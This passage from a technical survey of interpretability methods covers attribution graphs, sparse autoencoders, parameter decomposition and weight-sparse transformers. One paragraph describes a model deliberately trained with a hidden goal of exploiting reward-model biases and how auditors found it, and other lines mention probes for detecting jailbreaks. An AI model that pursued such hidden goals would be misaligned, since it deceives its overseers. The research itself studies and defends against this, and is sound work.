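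Holding the attention proportions and scaling factors fixed makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, so the researchers can draw these effects as an attribution graph. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs. Each arrow from a feature is labeled with that feature's activation multiplied by a weight. To use made-up numbers, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature contributes 2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1.8 and an error term contributes −0.5, the total input to "say Austin" is 3.3.

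Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. An automatic procedure removes the least influential nodes and arrows, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes and losing about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand. In the Dallas example below, the "Texas" group includes a feature that responds to law and government in Texas, although the law is irrelevant to that prompt.

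### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or worked out the state first.

In the longer route through the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features that promote the name of a capital. Both then activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin" features, so part of the answer comes from a shortcut.

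Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original. They chose the groups of features first, then pushed each group's activation below zero and measured the effects:

- Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital". The model named other state capitals.
- Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas".
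- Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

They also ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the "California" features. When they suppressed "Texas" in the original prompt and activated "California" instead, the model output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't produce the capital of California. Some swaps with places other than US states needed a stronger intervention.

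The effects on other features are weaker evidence than the changed answers. The method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so some effects before that layer agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to the model's outputs.

### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues also traced how Haiku calculates 36 + 59. One path computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which promotes answers ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, one of them at about 92. Combining a sum near 92 with a last digit of 5 gives 95.

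The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is necessary because a transcoder feature can't detect a particular sum in one step. A feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, that total is positive, so the input for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must be positive too. A feature that detected a sum of 5 in one step would therefore also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

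Reversing the features for "ends in 6" made the model answer 98, and reversing those for "ends in 9" made it answer 91. The first answer has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9, but this may be a coincidence, because the same pattern would have made the second answer 92, from 6 + 6.

Parts of this account also apply to other sums. Features that promote numbers ending in 5, for instance, receive input from both "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features, through weights that don't depend on the prompt. Such weights are usually hard to interpret because millions of features share the residual stream, and two features can have a large weight between them without ever being active together. Addition is easier because the researchers could consider only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible problems. Even so, the 18-layer model has 2,931 features prominent in two-digit addition.

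Ameisen and colleagues could also check their labels by testing every pair of numbers up to 99. They had made numerous mistakes when they used sample texts alone, such as mistaking a "6 + 9" feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5. They expect labels to be harder to get right in areas such as refusals, where nobody can list every case.

### How closely the replacement matches the original

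The corrected model reproduces the original's output by design, so testing the replacement without corrections is more informative. For the 18-layer model, the uncorrected replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts on which the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80 per cent, which excluded many easy cases. The table shows other results for the largest transcoder they trained on each model.

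| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The reconstruction error is roughly the share of the MLP outputs that the features do not reproduce. It is almost twice as high for Haiku, despite three times as many features.

These errors matter more when an explanation has to trace the output back to the input. In one graph for the 18-layer model, 61 per cent of the influence on the output ran from the input tokens through features, and the rest started in error terms. With single-layer transcoders, that share was 37 per cent. A more lenient score, which gives partial credit for each step, was about the same for both (80 and 78 per cent).

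To test the steps themselves, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in the corrected model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The differences grew considerably over later layers. They conclude that their descriptions may be right at a very coarse level but are much less reliable about effects many layers away.

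Lindsey and colleagues judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even in those, they write, the findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Neither the quarter figure nor the other percentages measure how much of Haiku's computation anyone understands.

### What the graphs leave out

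Because the attention proportions are fixed, a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why a head attended to a particular token. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but omits the important step, in which an induction head finds the token that followed the previous "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues had already explained this mechanism in small models, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that their method is a step backwards here.

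The same gap affects multiple-choice questions. Haiku picked option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that it did so because a feature marked B as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

Error terms cause a different kind of failure, because they affect other nodes but have no inputs to trace. In one example, a user asked for malware using scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't tell what had triggered the refusal.

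The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive feature can be just as important. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when a question is about a well-known person. To explain a confident answer, an analyst needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, but this approach requires knowing what to compare.

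### Different dictionaries for the same model

A larger dictionary reduces the reconstruction error but can make the features too specific, a problem known as feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features that were active on some of the prompts became narrower as the transcoder grew. In a related problem, feature absorption, a specific feature is active instead of a general one on some inputs, so the general feature may represent US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

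The dictionary also depends on the random numbers an SAE starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in these numbers. When each SAE had 131,000 features for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features appeared in more than one SAE. They found the same problem in three models and several SAE designs, though SAEs with the penalty described above were more stable than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

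Tests with artificial data, where researchers choose the true features, support this caution. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests for four leading SAE designs. In the conference version, three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, though they explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the data. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in important ways, but the result shows that a low reconstruction error doesn't prove that an SAE has found the right features.

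### Features with a shape

Some of the instability may arise because SAEs describe everything with straight directions. Dooms and Gauderis (2025) show in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* that activations for the first digits of a year can form a circle. An SAE needs many features to cover a circle, each covering a short stretch, and two SAEs may divide the circle at different points.

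A bilinear autoencoder can treat the circle as one feature, because it works with products of activations. Its simplest feature is (w·x)², the squared component of the activation vector x along a direction w. Adding the squares for the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives 25 at (5, 0), (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which all lie on a circle of radius 5. The same sum is 5 at (1, 2), which is nearer the centre.

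The autoencoder reconstructs the table of all products of pairs of entries in x, instead of x itself. For (3, 4), this table has rows (9, 12) and (12, 16). The table for (−3, −4) is the same, so the method can't distinguish a vector from its opposite. But analysts can calculate the shape of each feature from the autoencoder's weights, without running any text through the model.

In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) found that features combining a few directions reconstructed the activations of the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 better than features with one direction. Five dimensions were enough to describe most of the combined features well. One feature arranged uses of "drug" among common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol.

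Dooms and colleagues also compared bilinear autoencoders that differed only in the strength of their sparsity penalty. The individual features agreed by only 15 to 50 per cent, while the spaces they spanned agreed by more than 90 per cent if the penalties were similar. Both results can hold because different sets of directions can span the same space. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the same plane as (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), though the pairs share no direction. They have not yet ablated these features, so it isn't known whether the model's behaviour depends on them.

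### Simple probes do better

Even an imperfect dictionary could be useful if it let researchers do something they otherwise couldn't. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this on a practical task, detecting harmful requests. They compared two kinds of probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of all the activations, while their SAE probe used only a few SAE features. They expected the SAE probe to rely less on accidental patterns in the training examples and so to work better on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

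The linear probe did better. It had a slight advantage, because the team had used SAE features to find and remove accidental patterns from the data before testing both probes. Still, this simple method found a useful direction that the SAE features didn't provide. Either the model has no single feature for harmful intent, or the SAE failed to find it.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found similar results across many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. SAEs at first seemed good at finding accidental patterns and poor-quality data, but simpler methods did about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a recurring pattern, in which promising results disappeared once the researchers found a strong alternative to compare with.

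Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority because of the probe experiment and other evidence, including other teams' failures to steer models or make them forget information. But Google DeepMind continued to support the method. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders for its open Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

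### The case for using features anyway

Sam Marks, who had used SAEs in his own research, objected that the probe experiment didn't test how well SAEs describe a model. He argued that even with a perfect dictionary, an SAE probe might not handle new kinds of examples much better than a linear probe, and he found the arguments that it would fairly weak. A member of the DeepMind team replied that if SAEs are studied for their practical usefulness, they should help with important tasks, and that such a clear gap suggested the SAEs were missing concepts. Both points are reasonable. The experiment is stronger evidence against using SAEs as detectors than against using them for exploration.

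Defenders of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) see the most promise in using them for exploration. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) titled their paper "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts" (cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026). Unlike a probe, an SAE doesn't need labelled examples of what it is supposed to detect. *BehaviorBox*, for example, trains an SAE on words in context, together with the probabilities that language models gave them, to find specific kinds of text on which one model does better than another.

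Marks sees more value in using SAEs to remove a known problem without labelled examples of it. In earlier work, he and his colleagues worked with a classifier that read short biographies and relied partly on gender. People looked through its SAE features and switched off those related to gender. Someone later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepts that this makes the task less impressive but thinks the approach could still help where no such shortcut exists. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists this study among several early successes, but notes that each looks at a single example and that their comparisons were not all equally strict.

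Learned features might also be used to audit models. Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting known biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues studied this model with a transcoder and found a feature for the idea of reward-model biases. The feature was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only 1 of 100 when they removed the conversation format from the same text. Suppressing this feature and related ones reduced the probability that the model would add the extra verse from about 48 to 12 per cent.

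This is more informative than a probe's result because it connects the hidden goal to particular behaviour. But Lindsey and colleagues knew the goal from the start. In a separate exercise, where auditors had to discover it, Marks reports that searching the training data by meaning also worked. An auditor who has only the finished model can't search its training data, so features may be most valuable in that case. Outside researchers can now test this, since Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) provides software for drawing attribution graphs of popular models with public weights.

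## Can a network's own weights be split into readable parts?

A transcoder has far more hidden units than the MLP it imitates, so it can compute functions that the original layer could not. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) argues that this difference limits how the transcoder's explanations can be used. A transcoder feature doesn't correspond to particular weights in the original model, so an engineer who wants to change a behaviour can't tell which weights to edit. The two models may also reach the same outputs by different steps, so they may diverge on new kinds of text. Researchers also have to guess in advance what form the computation takes, and a wrong guess can give the transcoder a structure that the original lacks. Bushnaq and colleagues regard feature splitting as an example.

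Their alternative is an architecture-preserving decomposition, in which any combination of parts is a set of weights the original architecture could have. But many such splits are possible, so the method needs a rule for choosing one.

### Four demands on the parts

Each part is a matrix of rank one, the outer product of two vectors u and v. Given an input x, it outputs u multiplied by the dot product v·x, so its output depends only on the component of x along v.

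Suppose a weight matrix has rows (3, 2) and (6, −2). It is the sum of a part with rows (3, 0) and (6, 0) and a part with rows (0, 2) and (0, −2). For the input (1, 0), the output (3, 6) comes entirely from the first part, and for (0, 1), the output (2, −2) comes entirely from the second. Splitting the matrix by rows also gives two rank-one parts, but then the output for each input depends on both parts. If the network mostly receives inputs like these two, the first split is a better guide to what it does.

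Bushnaq and colleagues make four demands:

1. The parts add up to the original weights.
2. Each input needs as few parts as possible.
3. Removing the other parts, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each part is as simple as possible.

A matrix may be split into more parts than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A remainder term is added to the parts so that they always sum exactly to the original matrix, and a penalty keeps this remainder small.

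The third demand rules out decompositions that act as lookup tables, with one part for each training example. Suppose a matrix copies a two-dimensional input. For the input (0.6, 0.8), the outer product of that vector with itself gives the right output, and a similar part handles (0.8, 0.6). A remainder makes the parts sum to the original matrix, and each input needs only one part. But if the second part stays on for the first input, it adds (0.768, 0.576), and the output becomes (1.368, 1.376) instead of (0.6, 0.8). Feature splitting resembles such a lookup table, so the same demand should prevent it.

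The demand also allows explanations to be combined. If one set of parts accounts for one input and another set accounts for a second input, both sets together should still give the right output for each. Otherwise, explanations of single inputs might never combine into an explanation of the network.

### Estimating which parts matter

No one can test every combination of removals, so the method trains a second network to estimate how important each part is. For each part at each token, it outputs an importance g between 0 and 1. The training program then multiplies the part by

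m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is any number from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. A part with an importance of 0 may have any strength, and one with an importance of 0.4 may have any strength from 0.4 to 1.

Training pushes the importances down while keeping the altered model's output close to the original's. A part's importance can therefore stay low only if weakening that part barely changes the output. If two parts cancel each other out, both count as important, because removing just one changes the output even though removing both does not.

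### From attribution to adversarial search

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025). They reasoned that everything a network learns in training is stored in its weights, so its mechanisms should be directions in the space of all weights. A fact such as "the sky is blue" might involve neurons in several layers and still correspond to one such direction.

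An attribution-based method split a network's weights into components that each spanned the whole network. For each input, it used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output, kept the k components with the highest estimates, and trained those to reproduce the output. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, including one that computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons.

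However, each component took up as much memory as the network itself, the method worked only for a narrow range of settings such as k, and gradients are often a poor estimate of importance. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced the large components with rank-one parts of single matrices, the fixed k with learned importances, and the gradient estimates with random values of r. This version worked on the same toy models and on two harder ones where the first method had failed. But it splits a mechanism that spans several matrices into several parts, which researchers have to group afterwards.

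Christensen and Smith (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025) adapted the stochastic method to transformers. They trained a two-layer model with one head per layer on a task that requires an induction head, and the decomposition recovered the expected circuit. Five of the six query, key and value matrices needed one part each, while the last value matrix needed 11, probably because it has to carry the identity of any of 128 tokens.

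Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 Small, using two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Suppressing two parts, one active on "obe" and one on "Bryant", made "basketball" much less likely and hardly affected the golf sentence. After they suppressed the link from Woods to golf, the model could still name Tiger Woods as golf's most famous athlete. But two sentences use so little of GPT-2 that training can write new computation into the unused parts. They added training terms to discourage this. They also accept that most of their evidence comes from ablations, with no known answer to compare against.

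Random strengths also rarely produce the most damaging combination of removals. The April 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, therefore adds a search that adjusts r to make the output as wrong as possible, and trains the parts to keep the error small even then. It also penalises parts that are important on many inputs, because a single rank-one matrix can do two separate jobs. For example, if two parts write along the same direction u but read along v₁ and v₂, their sum reads along v₁ + v₂ and still has rank one.

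### A language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They decomposed the 28 million parameters in its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the embeddings, which hold the rest. They allowed for 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 ended up in use. On average, 205 parts were important at each token.

The table shows how well the parts reproduce the model without the remainder. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss as the parts.

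| Parts used | Loss | Training compute matched |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Parts multiplied by their importance | 2.99 | 9% |

The parts rated important alone therefore give a model about as good as the original was after an eighth of its training. Adding the parts rated unimportant at random strengths lowers the loss, so they still contribute.

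The adversarial search caused far more damage. After 20 steps, the divergence from the original's predictions was 0.83, which means the probability of a token the original favours typically fell by more than half. The divergence rose to 3.84 after 80 steps and 25.3 after 160, when the predictions had almost nothing in common with the original's. The decomposition therefore doesn't fully meet the third demand. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think it should, because a long enough search can exploit tiny interference between parts that play almost no role on a given input. But they have no principled way to decide how much robustness is enough.

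VPD had a lower loss than transcoders with the same number of active parts, for each of three ways of counting those parts. The comparison was uneven because researchers trained VPD on the model's final output and the transcoders on each MLP's output. When both were trained on the same objectives, VPD's advantage disappeared, although its results depended less on the evaluation objective.

VPD had a clearer advantage in avoiding feature splitting. When the researchers raised the number of available parts eightfold, VPD still used only 6,500 to 7,000 of them (counted slightly differently from the figure above), while the transcoders used nearly every feature they had. To test readability, the researchers had another language model pick out the one text out of five on which a part was not active. The model did about as well with VPD parts as with ordinary transcoder features once the researchers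 ignored importances below 0.1.

### Attention that no single head performs

The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues take the attention proportions as given. VPD also splits the query and key matrices, so an analyst can ask where the proportions come from. A head's score for how well position i matches position j is a sum over pairs of one query part and one key part, and each pair contributes

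(v_q·xᵢ)(u_q·u_k)(v_k·xⱼ)

The first factor is how strongly the query part responds at position i, and the last is how strongly the key part responds at position j. The middle factor depends only on the weights, the head and the distance between the two positions. The second layer uses 15 query parts and 48 key parts, which gives 720 pairs.

The largest query part and the largest key part are active on almost every token, and together they increase attention to nearby positions. One head in this layer gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token, and researchers would normally call it the previous-token head. But the pair acts in several heads. Removing its query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query part had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the behaviour comes from the pair rather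 than from one head.

The same query part also works with a key part for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, which lets various heads find the last boundary in the text. A more specialised pair links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it" or "there", but it often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues know less about what information the heads move. When they compared the parts of the residual stream that different heads read and write, most of the similarities were close to what random matrices would give.

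### Why the model predicts "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the circuit behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the parts fixed and estimated their importances again for this one output. When they asked only that the remaining parts predict "her" on their own, six were left, in two paths:

- Two parts in the first layer's MLP respond to "princess". In the last layer, a value part reads the result and an output part adds it at "lost", which raises the score of "her". The attention comes from the model's general tendency to look at the previous token.
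- Two parts in the third layer's MLP respond to "lost" as a verb and raise the scores of pronouns that could follow it.

This explanation seems complete, and some evidence supports it. Removing the output part from the original model changes its top prediction to "his". The six parts also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess".

But the six parts give "her" a higher probability (0.895) than the whole model does, because they leave out the computation that favours other words. When a short adversarial search changed the strengths of the discarded parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit that had to withstand this search needed 150 parts, and even then the search lowered the probability to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues trace the same two main paths through the larger circuit and don't attempt to explain the rest.

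The larger circuit for "The prince lost his crown" had 160 parts, including 95 of the 150 from the first prompt at the same positions. The small circuit from the "prince" prompt predicts "his" even when the text contains "princess". This suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun by default and changes that prediction only in response to a female word.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that many published circuits probably have the flaw shown by the gap between 6 and 150 parts, because researchers usually test whether a circuit is sufficient by removing everything else at once.

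### One edit by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model directly to turn emoticons such as ":)" into the surprised face ":o". Most colons aren't part of an emoticon, so the edit had to target only those that are. They found six parts in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly respond to the same character elsewhere. In one of these parts, they kept the read direction and replaced the write direction with the one that raises the score of "o".

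The edit worked, which supports the claim that engineers can use parts of the original weights. However, conventional training did better. A small correction to the same matrix (a LoRA), trained on 947 examples, produced the surprised face with fewer side effects. A LoRA trained on only ten examples had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more in other text. Bushnaq and colleagues also admit that they cherry-picked the task because the model had parts devoted to it. They think such edits could be useful where labelled examples are scarce or where people need to understand the change.

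The other practical claim, that a decomposition in the original form should carry over better to new kinds of data, is still supported mostly by argument. The experiments don't compare VPD with transcoders on a kind of text that was new to both.

### What the decomposition costs and assumes

The largest model VPD has been applied to so far is about half the size of GPT-2 Small. The network that estimates importance is a transformer with eight layers and a width of 2,048. Its stated dimensions imply about 540 million weights, some 19 times as many as the matrices it helps to split. It also reads the original model's activations at every layer and at both earlier and later tokens. Later tokens are relevant because the "princess" parts matter only if a later position uses their output. But relying on this network weakens the argument from functional form, because the rule for when each part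 matters is in a much larger network that nobody has interpreted, even though the parts themselves are in the original's form.

The decomposition doesn't make the whole model much shorter to describe either. Each part of an attention matrix contains 1,536 numbers and each part of an MLP matrix contains 3,840, so the parts in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. But a reader needs at most about 800,000 of these numbers for one token.

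How to measure simplicity is also unsettled. VPD favours parts that have rank one and are rarely important, but Bushnaq and colleagues call these properties stand-ins for what they want, a short description of the computation, including the nonlinearities. Some parts still seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when their reading was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. Bushnaq and colleagues' circuit graphs show how strongly one part influences another on a given text, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone.

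In a toy model, researchers can check the parts against mechanisms they already know. For a language model, they don't know the mechanisms, or even whether any exist. Bushnaq and colleagues call parts that meet all four demands strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but only if one accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy models. Their method assumes that a network uses different parts for different inputs. The loss table only partly supports this, because the model gets noticeably worse without the parts rated unimportant. The researchers suggest that a future version could rank parts by importance, letting readers choose between a short, rough description and a longer, more accurate one.

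### Sparse read and write connections

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (August 2026), Yan, Huang and colleagues do not use the importance network. They approximate a weight matrix W by a product AB, where most entries of both A and B are zero. Each unit between A and B is again a rank-one part, but it reads from only a few inputs and writes to only a few outputs.

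An algorithm borrowed from model compression looks for the A and B that best reproduce the matrix's outputs on sample text, given a fixed number of nonzero entries. It can also work from the weights alone. With that number set to a quarter of the entries in W, the version without text approximated W more closely (an error of 37 per cent, compared with 42), but the version with text stayed closer to the model's behaviour.

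Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix at a time in models from GPT-2 Small to Qwen3.5-27B. In GPT-2, their method needed a few thousand tokens of text, while a transcoder needed about a million to do as well. They also tested VPD on the same matrix. The original version stopped improving before it matched the other methods, so they used a modified version trained to reproduce the matrix's own outputs. This suggests that VPD may not transfer easily to other models, but the result comes from the developers of a rival method, and VPD was designed to decompose a whole model at once.

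For several standard tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun, the new method needed fewer connections to reproduce the behaviour than a transcoder or the modified VPD. Counting connections favours the new method, since each part of an ordinary rank-one decomposition of that GPT-2 matrix can have up to 3,840 of them. The count is also partly arbitrary, because rotating the residual stream changes which entries are zero without changing the network's behaviour. A part that writes to few coordinates therefore isn't necessarily simpler in any deeper sense. Yan and colleagues describe their circuits as local and non-unique, and say that the units can change with the sample text, the starting point and the number of entries allowed.

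Small errors add up when the method replaces every matrix. With all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small in the new form, the loss was 3.90. Retraining the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44. That is about the same loss as a model of equal size that Yan and colleagues had trained with sparse weights from the start, and the retraining used less than 1 per cent as much text. But the retrained network no longer approximates each original matrix separately, so its parts explain GPT-2 only as far as the retraining preserved the original computation.

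## Can a network be trained so that its weights are readable?

Yan and colleagues had to retrain GPT-2 after rewriting its matrices, because small errors had added up. If researchers have to retrain a network anyway, they can also train one from scratch and design it to be readable. They have tried this by allowing the network very few weights, choosing a nonlinearity they can analyze with algebra, and building in named concepts.

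### Nearly all weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI in which most weights are zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Most of the models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. The training data was Python code generated by earlier OpenAI models.

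After each training step, the program keeps the largest entries of every weight matrix, whether positive or negative, and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix with the entries 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 may keep two of them, the last two become zero. They can return later, because each step still updates every entry. Training starts with a dense model, which may use all its weights, and usually lowers the limit gradually over the first half of the run. (Mixture-of-experts models are sparse in a different sense. They use only some of their weights for each token, but nearly all the weights are nonzero.)

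Zeros in the weights give individual coordinates of the residual stream a meaning that they lack in an ordinary transformer, because rotating the stream would make those weights nonzero. For example, a neuron that reads only the first of two coordinates has weights of (1, 0), but after a 45-degree rotation it would need weights of about (0.71, 0.71). A model allowed only a few nonzero weights therefore does better if it keeps a concept on one coordinate than if it spreads the concept over several.

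The model keeps one dense part, a 2,048-by-2,048 table that scores every possible next token based only on the current token. These bigram statistics are easy to interpret, and storing them in the table means the sparse weights don't have to encode them.

### Circuits for 20 Python tasks

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task, the model chooses whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task.

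Each node of a circuit is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The search program learns an on-off switch for each node and fixes each switched-off node at its average activation. It keeps as few nodes as it can while holding the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the correct token.

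A sparse model and a dense one predicted Python code about equally well, but the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient by this test.

Lowering the number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping that number fixed makes circuits smaller and predictions better, because the nonzero weights can go in more places and each neuron has fewer of them.

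### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose the code so far is `print("hello`. The tokenizer treats the bracket and quotation mark in `("` as one token, and the circuit works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects opening quotation marks. It is positive for both `("` and `('`.
2. Another neuron in that layer records the type. It is positive for `("` and negative for `('`.
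3. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query is practically constant, so the last token always looks for an opening quotation mark, whatever the string contains.
4. The head copies the type to the last position. A positive value raises the score of `")` and a negative value raises the score of `')`.

This explanation includes every weight that the circuit needs, whereas an attribution graph leaves out why a head attends to a particular token. But the circuit uses only 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's channels to the rest of the network. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in ordinary Python code.

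Another circuit, less tidy than the one for quotation marks, tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the token that gives its value, such as `set()`. When the name appears again, a second head matches it to that copy and retrieves the value. An induction head works in much the same way.

### A bracket counter that fails on long lists

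After the last item of a Python list, the model has to write `]` if the list is flat and `]]` if it is nested inside another list. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found for this task has three steps:

1. A value channel detects opening brackets.
2. An attention head pays equal attention to every token so far, so it averages the detector over the text. It writes the average to one coordinate of the residual stream.
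3. A second head compares this average with a threshold and promotes `]]` if the average is higher.

An average is a poor way to count because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the detector outputs 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and that the model closes two brackets when the average exceeds 0.15 and one otherwise. A flat list with one opening bracket in ten tokens averages 0.1, and a nested list with two in ten averages 0.2, so the model is right both times. But if the nested list has 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one bracket. A stray opening bracket in a comment can also push a flat list over the threshold.

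The researchers predicted both mistakes from the circuit and then produced them in the full, unpruned model, which is understanding in Sharkey and colleagues' sense. Dense models of similar ability also had the weakness on long lists. The researchers didn't trace the mechanism in those models, so the dense models may fail for a different reason.

The bracket circuit also needed more manual work. The researchers removed some redundant parts and rescaled two activations to compensate. They interpreted three circuits in all, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

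### Do the pruned circuits match the models?

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits for two tasks involving pronouns, but the advantage was less consistent for a task involving question marks.

But Drori also found that pruning can produce a circuit for a task the model never learned. In this made-up task, the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95 per cent of the answers right. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes, so a circuit for the made-up task was only slightly harder to find.

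Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him" because the pronoun refers to the first person. The prompts used for pruning always contained a man and a woman. A circuit could therefore choose the pronoun by the first name's gender or by the opposite of the second name's, but only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81 per cent of same-gender prompts, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and many of the 77 runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that were almost always wrong on same-gender prompts.

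Bushnaq and colleagues found a similar problem when their circuit for "her" grew from 6 to 150 parts under a stricter test. A program that can switch off any combination of nodes can find combinations whose removal happens to help. Drori set switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. The 16-fold difference therefore means that small circuits are easier to find in sparse models, but a stricter test of faithfulness might change the ratio. The evidence for the bracket counter is stronger because predictions based on it held in the unpruned model.

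### Testing one weight at a time

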